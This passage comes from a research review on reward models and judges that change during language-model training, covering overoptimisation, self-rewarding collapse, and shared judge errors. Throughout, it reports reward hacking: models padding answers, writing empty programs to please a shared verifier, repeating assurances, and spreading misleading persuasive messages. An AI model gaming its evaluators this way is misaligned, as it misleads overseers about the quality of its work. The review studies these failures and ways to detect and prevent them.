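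Overoptimisation became milder with each round but remained after the fourth, and improvement levelled off after about three rounds. In the later rounds, average quality stayed positive at distances from the starting policy where it had dropped below zero in the first round.

The choice of training data made a large difference. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Sampling from all rounds while keeping the total size constant did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having more labels, and less from replaying older answers, a technique that steadies adversarial training.

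Results also depended on the policy's starting point in each round, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average quality at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The reward model had improved by then, but the policy no longer varied its answers enough to find better ones. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

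The researchers also tried averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither method had a clear advantage over using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores performed almost as well as pooling the labels. Human labels are noisier than those from a single fixed model, so retraining on them may reduce overoptimisation more slowly.

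### Failures that joint training creates

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write programs and to judge them. As verifier, the model compares two of its own programs and gives each a score v between 0 and 1. Test cases then give each program a label y, which is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Two of the failures the researchers encountered would not arise with a fixed judge.

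The verifier could learn to give every program a middling score, because with a reward of 1 − |v − y|, a score of 0.5 receives 0.5 whether or not the program works. Singh and colleagues therefore give the reward only when v is within 0.2 of y. The table shows the average reward for a middling score and for a confident "correct", with and without this threshold.

| Chance that the program is correct | v = 0.5, no threshold | v = 1, no threshold | v = 0.5, with threshold | v = 1, with threshold |
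|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Even without the threshold, a middling score is never the only score with the highest average reward. But an unsure verifier gains little by choosing a score near 0 or 1, and 0.5 carries no risk. The threshold removes that safe option and any reward for expressing doubt, so the scores are no longer reliable as probabilities.

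In the second failure, the generator drifted towards empty or trivially wrong programs, which the verifier could easily reject. This is an example of reward for agreement. Suppose both roles' rewards count equally and, on a hard problem, 10% of the model's attempts are correct and it judges 70% of them correctly, with full confidence. Its total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. If it writes only empty programs and rejects them all, it solves nothing, but its total reward rises to 0 + 1 = 1.

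Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so two empty programs earn no reward in either role. A pair of one correct and one obviously wrong program is still easy to judge, but the model has to solve the problem at least once to benefit from it.

One baseline was the same model trained only to write programs. Both methods had eight attempts per problem, which joint training split into four programs and four judgments. Another baseline was a jointly trained model whose verifier scored programs one at a time instead of in pairs. In the second comparison, each model wrote 16 programs and used its own verifier to choose one.

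| Gain from V1's joint training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, compared with training only to write | +2.9 points | +2.7 points | +8.7 points |
| Best of 16, compared with scoring programs singly | +6.5 points | +6.8 points | +7.3 points |

Joint training therefore improved the programs, even with half as many attempts at writing them. CodeContests has 165 problems, so the largest gain is equivalent to about 14 of them. Some of the improvement may come simply from practice at judging code. In a third comparison, the model again trained in both roles, but the verifier practised on programs that the original model had written before training began. This version did worse on all three benchmarks than the one that judged its own current programs, which is evidence that the verifier benefits from practising on the generator's current programs.

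When the generator and verifier share weights, an update that makes the model more likely to mark requirements as met also raises the reward without improving any answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) faces this risk because it uses one model to write answers and to check them against a list of requirements, and the generator's reward depends on how many requirements the verifier marks as met. It trains the verifier on labelled examples to counteract this, but finds that labels alone do not fully solve the problem, so it adds a penalty for marking requirements as met when the answer fails them.

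Separate weights do not guarantee stability either. In *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generation, a fixed reward model left the amount of motion unchanged and lowered image quality by eight points. Simple joint training raised the motion score to 0.896 at step 300, but the score had fallen to 0.194 by step 750. In a second run, with a generator learning rate 2.5 times higher, it had fallen to 0.167 by step 450. The slower generator may have delayed the collapse, as the theory of timescale ratios suggests, but two runs are too few to establish this.

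### Deciding when to update

RACE, a system by Chen and colleagues, uses the state of training to determine when to update the judge's criteria. A single language model with 8 billion parameters alternates between answering prompts and writing *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. A smaller, fixed model scores each answer against the rubric.

RACE first sorts the prompts whose answers all received nearly the same score. If the answers are alike, it leaves the prompt out of the policy's update. If they differ, it attributes the similar scores to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for later rubric training.

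RACE stops training the policy when the share of prompts with high, nearly identical scores, averaged over recent steps, passes a threshold. It then trains the rubric writer on the saved pairs until the rubric writer's reward stops improving, and returns to the policy. RACE automatically adjusts the thresholds so that policy phases last about 25 steps and rubric phases about 12.

| Method | Average on eight benchmarks | Ability of rubrics to tell good answers from bad |
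|---|---|---|
| RACE, switching triggered by events | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| RACE with random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| RACE with fixed phases of equal length | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| RACE with thresholds that do not adjust | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| RACE without leaving out uninformative prompts | 70.8 | 48.7 |

The last column gives scores on RewardBench2, a test for reward models. Switching in response to events was better on both measures, and the difference was larger for the rubrics. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the fixed schedule gave the rubric writer as many steps as the policy, whereas RACE gave it about half as many and changed roles more often. A fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would show how much of the gain depends on responding to events. Leaving out uninformative prompts raised the benchmark average at least as much as the triggers did.

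The rubric writer's reward also depends on the old rubric's ranking. Suppose the old rubric scored two answers 0.81 and 0.80. A new rubric that puts the same answer ahead by 0.05 earns the maximum reward of 1, and one that puts the other answer ahead by 0.05 earns −1. But the original difference of 0.01 may be noise, and if the old ranking was wrong, RACE trains the rubric writer to put the worse answer further ahead.

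*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can change the judge's criteria, how each one produces a score, and how the scores combine. Suppose a policy learns to impress the judge with invented statistics. A new criterion for supporting evidence may barely lower the total score if it is only one part of an average, whereas a separate penalty for unsupported figures could target this behavior.

Every five policy updates, a language-model agent in EvoRS inspects recent answers and their scores. If it finds a clear fault, it proposes several revised reward systems. EvoRS applies the current system and each proposal to the same saved answers, then adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault without disrupting scores that were already sound. If none helps, it keeps the current system. The table gives average scores from three outside judges.

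| Training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final reward system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

EvoRS improved on the starting model by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 in roleplay. A separate audit found that the rate of known reward-hacking patterns in writing fell from 7.7% to 6.5% with EvoRS but rose to 13.8% with the fixed rubric.

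The fourth row, which uses the final reward system from the start, is close to a strict freezing test. If EvoRS had helped only by finding a better reward system, this should have worked equally well. In roleplay, doing so gave no improvement over the starting model. This is some of the best evidence that a reward can work by suiting the policy's current stage, though the difference on writing tasks was only 0.7 points. The final system may also rely on earlier versions to have removed faults that it no longer checks for.

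### Self-rewarding models without an anchor

In *self-rewarding* training, the reward comes from the policy's own judgments or from agreement among its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. After each answer, they asked the same model whether the answer was correct and used the log probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Because the model was judging its own answers, each update could also change its standards.

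Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with the true answers. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The answers contained many empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final result many times. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a set of problems with known answers.

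Adding three frozen models to the judging made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy remained stable when the judge could see the true answers to 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly when the judge could see 1% of them.

The logarithm may help explain why so few known answers were enough. A persuasive phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge can see the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001% for a wrong one, the reward for that answer is −11.5. One such rejection cancels the gain from the phrase on about 120 other answers.

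Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, describe similar collapses under three other self-generated rewards. Rewards for confidence or low entropy can lead a policy to produce repetitive text, and rewards for agreement can make it consistently wrong, as in the consensus trap. In one of their remedies, the labels come from a teacher whose weights follow the policy slowly:

teacher ← α·teacher + (1 − α)·policy.

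With α = 0.99, for example, the teacher takes about 69 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the policy, so a brief mistake has little effect on the labels. In a second remedy, the model answers two differently worded versions of each problem, and the majority answer to one version serves as the label for the other.

Training was stable with both methods, but the gains in accuracy varied. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the slow teacher raised accuracy on grade-school problems to 92.4%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting. On a set of competition problems, it scored 14.5%, slightly below majority voting at 15.8%. Neither method introduces outside information, so a mistake that lasts long enough will reach the slow teacher, and rewording a problem will not expose a misconception that affects both versions.

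*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines when this kind of training collapses, using small neural networks that learn without labels. Collapse required a shared direction in the network, meaning that an update on one question moved the answers to all the others in the same way. Networks without this property were stable until the researchers added it back, and collapse became almost certain once the shared effect was as strong as each question's effect on its own answer. In ordinary networks, which have a strong shared direction, collapse also became more likely as the number of questions grew. Training that looks safe in a short trial on a small set of problems could therefore still fail at full scale. A language model uses the same weights for every question, so the condition probably applies to it, though this experiment does not establish how strongly.

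### The case for a frozen judge

Some researchers deliberately freeze the model that computes the reward. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kong, Wang and colleagues train chemistry models on pairs of opposite tasks, such as describing a molecule in words and reconstructing it from the description. They train one copy of a model to write descriptions, while a second, frozen copy calculates how likely it would be to recover the original molecule from each description. They freeze the second copy for efficiency and "to stabilize the reward landscape".

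If both copies learned at once, they could develop a private code that identified molecules but made poor descriptions. A frozen copy cannot adapt to such a code. Freezing a copy does not stop the policy from writing out the molecule's formula instead of a description, so the reward also includes a bonus for the correct format. The bonus is large enough that an answer in the wrong format cannot outscore one in the right format, however easy the molecule is to recover.

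In an iterative version, the copies stay frozen only temporarily. The tasks swap after each phase, so the improved model becomes the next judge. Kong and colleagues report gains of up to 55% on the main chemistry tasks. These results show that a frozen judge can train the policy well when the policy has a fixed input to recover, but they include no comparison with a judge that learns continuously.

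Direct comparisons of updated and frozen feedback models give mixed results. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a judge that changed with the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains an agent alongside a critic that comments on its work, freezing the critic lowered final performance in every environment tested. On an online-shopping task, training with the frozen critic worked well early on, but the agent's progress slowed as its remaining mistakes became subtler. A short experiment could therefore wrongly suggest that freezing the critic is better.

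Developers can also freeze one part of the judge and update another. RACE and EvoRS freeze the model that reads the answers and change its instructions. This limits how far the judge can drift, and people can read the new instructions before deciding whether to trust them. However, the judge keeps any blind spot in the frozen model that new instructions can't correct.

### The anchors behind each success

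The successful systems all had an anchor, at least within each phase of training.

| System | What changed besides the policy | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Reward model | Reference answers and a rule-based checker |
| V1 | Verifier with the policy's weights | Test cases for each program |
| Retraining in rounds | Reward model | New labels from a large fixed model, in place of people |
| Self-judging with some known answers | Judge with the policy's weights | True answers to 1% or 10% of problems |
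| Round-trip training | Scoring copy, between phases | The original input and a format check |
| RACE | Rubrics | A frozen judge |
| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring methods and their combination | A fixed scoring model and comparisons on saved answers |

These anchors differ in what they can detect. Test cases and reference answers provide evidence of correctness that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. But Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow. A policy rewarded only for the final result can guess the answer and invent the reasoning. Test cases can also miss faults in a program, and joint training will not reveal a fault that the tests never exercise.

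RACE and EvoRS use a frozen judge as an anchor, which is weaker because the judge can be consistently wrong. Their results on outside benchmarks and with outside judges suggest that such errors did not seriously harm the policy during the reported training. This is encouraging for writing and conversation, which have no answer key, but longer training could still expose flaws in the frozen model.

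Most of these experiments changed the updating method but kept the anchor the same, so they do not measure how much the anchor contributed. Rentschler and Roberts ran the clearest direct test, in which they prevented the collapse by changing only the share of problems with known answers.

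## Several models exploiting the same error in one judge

A single judge often scores several candidates. If a company trains five writing models on scores from the same reward model, all five are rewarded for anything the reward model overrates. They may then develop the same fault, in which case a selector that chooses among them can't avoid it.

Training experiments usually train one model at a time against a fixed judge, while studies of shared errors compare many models that have already been trained. The evidence that several models learn to exploit the same error therefore comes mainly from separate training runs against the same fixed judge.

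### Why the winning score is usually too high

A judge's score reflects an answer's quality plus the judge's error, so picking the highest score favours answers the judge overrates as well as good ones. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. Suppose a judge scores 16 equally good answers and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The winner is the answer the judge overrates most, and its score is on average about 1.77 too high. With 64 answers, the excess is 2.34. If quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner out of 16 is on average 1.25 better than a typical answer, but its score is also 1.25 too high, so half of its apparent lead is error.

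Arbuzov divides a judge's errors into noise, which changes from one judgment to the next, and bias, which stays the same. During training, noise favours different kinds of answer at different times, so its effects largely cancel. Bias favours the same kind of answer in every round and for every candidate, so two models that share no data or weights can learn the same fault from one judge.

### How an overrated style spreads

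Suppose a judge chooses among a large population of candidates, and 1% of them write in a style that it overrates. In each round, these candidates are 1.1 times as likely as the others to survive, and copies of the survivors fill the empty places. If s is the share of candidates that use the style after n rounds, then

s/(1 − s) = (0.01/0.99) × 1.1ⁿ.

Two randomly chosen candidates differ in style with probability 2s(1 − s). The table's last column shows how many candidates a developer would need to check for a 95% chance of finding the style, assuming they recognise it as a fault.

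| Round | Candidates using the style | Chance that two candidates differ | Candidates to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 299 |
| 25 | 9.9% | 17.8% | 29 |
| 49 | 51.9% | 49.9% | 5 |
| 75 | 92.8% | 13.4% | 2 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 1.4% | 1 |

Candidates disagree most after about 49 rounds, when half of them use the style, and disagreement then falls as the fault spreads to nearly all of them. Two candidates differ 2% of the time at the start and again after about 96 rounds, when 99% use the style, so comparing candidates can't distinguish a rare fault from a nearly universal one. However, the fault becomes easier to find by checking candidates against an outside standard as more of them have it.

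The same arithmetic applies to separately trained models if s is the share of each model's answers that use the style. A model that starts at 0.5% reaches 50% after 56 rounds, and one that starts at 2% gets there after 41. By round 100, their shares are 98.6% and 99.6%. The example assumes that the advantage stays at 1.1, but updating the judge could reduce or reverse it. It also assumes that every model produces the style at least occasionally.

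### Which errors a model finds

How often a model already produces a faulty answer matters about as much as how often the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure. In a training step with 256 answers, a fault that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times on average. A fault that appears in 0.3% of answers is rewarded only 0.7 times on average, even if the judge accepts it 95% of the time.

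They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one of seven fixed judges in each run. They studied 14 faults, each a kind of empty or evasive answer. The model almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first taught it to write them at controlled rates. The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first fault it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The evidence that the method is useful is therefore mainly for faults that a model already produces at a noticeable rate.

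The model exploited the judge's error only on problems it rarely solved. Training used GRPO, which measures each reward against the group's average. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer receives an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each of them receives about 0.5. On a hard problem, a faulty answer may be the only one the judge accepts, and so receive the larger advantage.

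Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest how several candidates could come to share a fault. In one set of three runs, they trained differently prepared models against the same judge, and the models did not all start with the same exploit. In four other runs, they planted two faults, one the model produced more often and one the judge accepted more often. The more common fault was dominant at first in every run, but by step 300 the other had replaced it in three of the four. In the fourth, the more acceptable fault had already disappeared from the model's answers. Once one exploit fills most of the answers, only something the judge accepts even more often can score above average. Candidates with different early faults could therefore end up sharing the one the judge accepts most often, as long as they still produce it occasionally.

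*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It planted four kinds of bias in a judge on two datasets. Models exploited the biases towards certain words and self-praise on both datasets. They did not exploit a bias about tone on one dataset or a bias about format on the other. The paper suggests that the models rarely produced the favoured behaviour in those two cases.

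The direction of a judge's errors matters too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. A program can work out exactly which facts each decision depends on, so every explanation's true score is known. One fixed judge checked whether an explanation's reasons were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model trained on its scores learned to pad its explanations. The judge's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.871.

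Other errors did less harm or a different kind of harm. Random mistakes in reading the explanations weakened the training signal, and mistakes that left the ranking of explanations intact did no harm. A judge that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the comparison under different conditions, including with models from two vendors. In all ten repeat runs, the model ended with a lower true score under the judge that ignored padding than under exact training, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. This is good evidence that one judge's error can harm separately trained models, although the size of the harm varied considerably.

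### Errors shared across problems

A model can also repeat a single error across many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, a fixed verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of accepted errors constant.

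Because all the problems train the same weights, each problem where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it elsewhere, and each problem where the verifier rejects it makes the model less likely to. In a simplified version of their analysis, the wrong answer gains on the correct one roughly when

u > V,

where V is the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and u is the share of the model's tendency to give the wrong answer that falls on problems where the verifier accepts it. If u is 80%, the error tends to grow while V is 60% and to shrink once V reaches 90%. An error can therefore spread early in training and recede later.

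Before training, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share after training was 16.0%, which is too uncertain to count as an increase. With three times the learning rate, the wrong answer accepted on all 64 problems became about 60 percentage points more common, while those accepted on only one problem still became rarer.

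The experiment involved one model, so it does not directly show how separate candidates affect each other, but one of its controls comes close. Li and colleagues gave each of 64 problems its own copy of the model and trained the copies separately from the same starting weights. Even when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the copies became less likely to give it. The verifier rewarded the wrong answer no more than the correct one, and training favours whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more likely. Separate candidates therefore do not necessarily converge on an error that their judge accepts. Convergence is more likely when the judge scores faulty work above good work, or when good answers are hard to find.

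The results also suggest fixing errors shared across problems before scattered ones. Li and colleagues compared two corrections to the verifier that each removed the same number of accepted errors. At the higher learning rate, removing the error shared by all the problems left the model 38 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones. At the lower rate, the difference was 8 points.

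### Training to win over an audience

An audience can act as a judge that many models try to please. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models with 8 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that appealed to simulated audiences. For each topic, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the winning message. In one version of the method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

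The table shows results for that version. The gain in win rate is how far above 50% the trained model scored in direct comparisons with the same model before training. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o marked as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
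| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the changes were small. In the sales task, Qwen produced about four more misleading pitches in 1,024, and its win rate barely moved. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audience's approval carried over to people to some extent.

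Each model competed only with its own messages, and the audience did not learn, but the results still allow a rough comparison of two models with the same judge. They give only weak evidence of convergence. On social media, the models' disinformation rates moved towards each other, narrowing the gap from 6.1 points to 0.7, as would happen if the audience drew both models towards one style. The gap hardly changed in sales and widened slightly in elections.

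### Why agreement among judges can mislead

Using several judges seems like an obvious safeguard, because an answer would then have to fool all of them. It works less well if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

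k/(1 + (k − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Even with more judges added at the same correlation, the panel would never be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

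*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so replacing judges with better ones may reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

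Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two judges both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and r is the correlation between their errors. In one of their comparisons of 15 models, r averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If both judges accept 20% of false claims, this difference lowers the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but replacing one judge with another that accepts only 10% lowers it to 6.3%.

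Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families had a small and inconsistent benefit. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activity in two ways. Pairs from different families shared slightly fewer mistakes than pairs from the same family under one method (8.9% against 9.8%) and slightly more under the other (8.9% against 8.4%).

Neither Kohli nor Gorbett and colleagues trained a model against the judges. Training could make shared errors more harmful, because a candidate searches for answers that score well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple search in which a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from several judges. Apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt, they prove that the winner's score is on average too high by at most

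√(2v·ln K),

where v is an upper limit on how widely the judges' average error varies. The proof assumes that very large errors are rare. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises the bound by 41%. Adding judges lowers v only to the extent that their errors differ.

They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges each give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 6, A may be better, or the answers may be equally good and all three judges may overrate A by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so measuring how much the judges disagree cannot distinguish them.

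Logic can sometimes reveal a shared error without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions of this kind proved that at least 2% to 11% of those claims were false. The check misses consistent mistakes, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

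### Judges kept out of training

Developers can also compare the training judge's scores with those of judges that took no part in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. A fixed judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. The judge was the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The panel of judges held out of training was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

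Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, supported the panel's judgments. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

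Each run trained one model, but the researchers repeated the medical experiment with the same weak judge and two larger models. The rate of wrongly credited criteria began near 39% for all three models and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the judge's errors affected them to a similar degree. However, all three models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the similar rates do not prove that they learned to exploit the same errors.

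Both training judges wrongly gave credit for partly met criteria, for points that an answer only implied, and for statements that were on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions by type. Both judges come from OpenAI, and models from one developer may share training data and methods. This is one reason to use a held-out judge from another developer. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, is also an OpenAI model. If it shared a fault with the training judge, the panel would not reject the criterion unanimously and the error would not be counted.

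A judge that doesn't favour models from its own family may still miss the same faults as those models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether Claude and GPT judges treated agents from their own family differently when deciding if an agent had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The estimated effects were −0.82 percentage points for Claude and +2.51 for GPT, and both uncertainty intervals included zero.

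Faulty scoring criteria can also mislead held-out judges. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained using the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Judges from outside the training process detected the problem only when they also stopped using the training criteria.

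A held-out judge's own mistakes can look like errors shared by the training judges. If the held-out judge underrates an answer by 2 points, every accurate training judge appears to overrate that answer by 2. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend comparing the training judges with two outside sources whose errors are unrelated. An exact checker and a held-out judge are a better pair than two similar language models.

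Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why some outside information about correctness is necessary. They analyse one model trained against a fixed verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. The full record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no method that uses only this record can reliably detect the wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful warning sign, a measure based on the model's own probabilities of how closely its ordinary answers resembled those it gave when it could see the criteria. This measure closely followed the panel's scores, but Moya and colleagues' result means it cannot work in every case.

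One proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust training. In a test on a language model, correctness had been falling while the verifier's reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the decline. If several candidates have learned the same fault from one judge, auditing any one of them can expose it.
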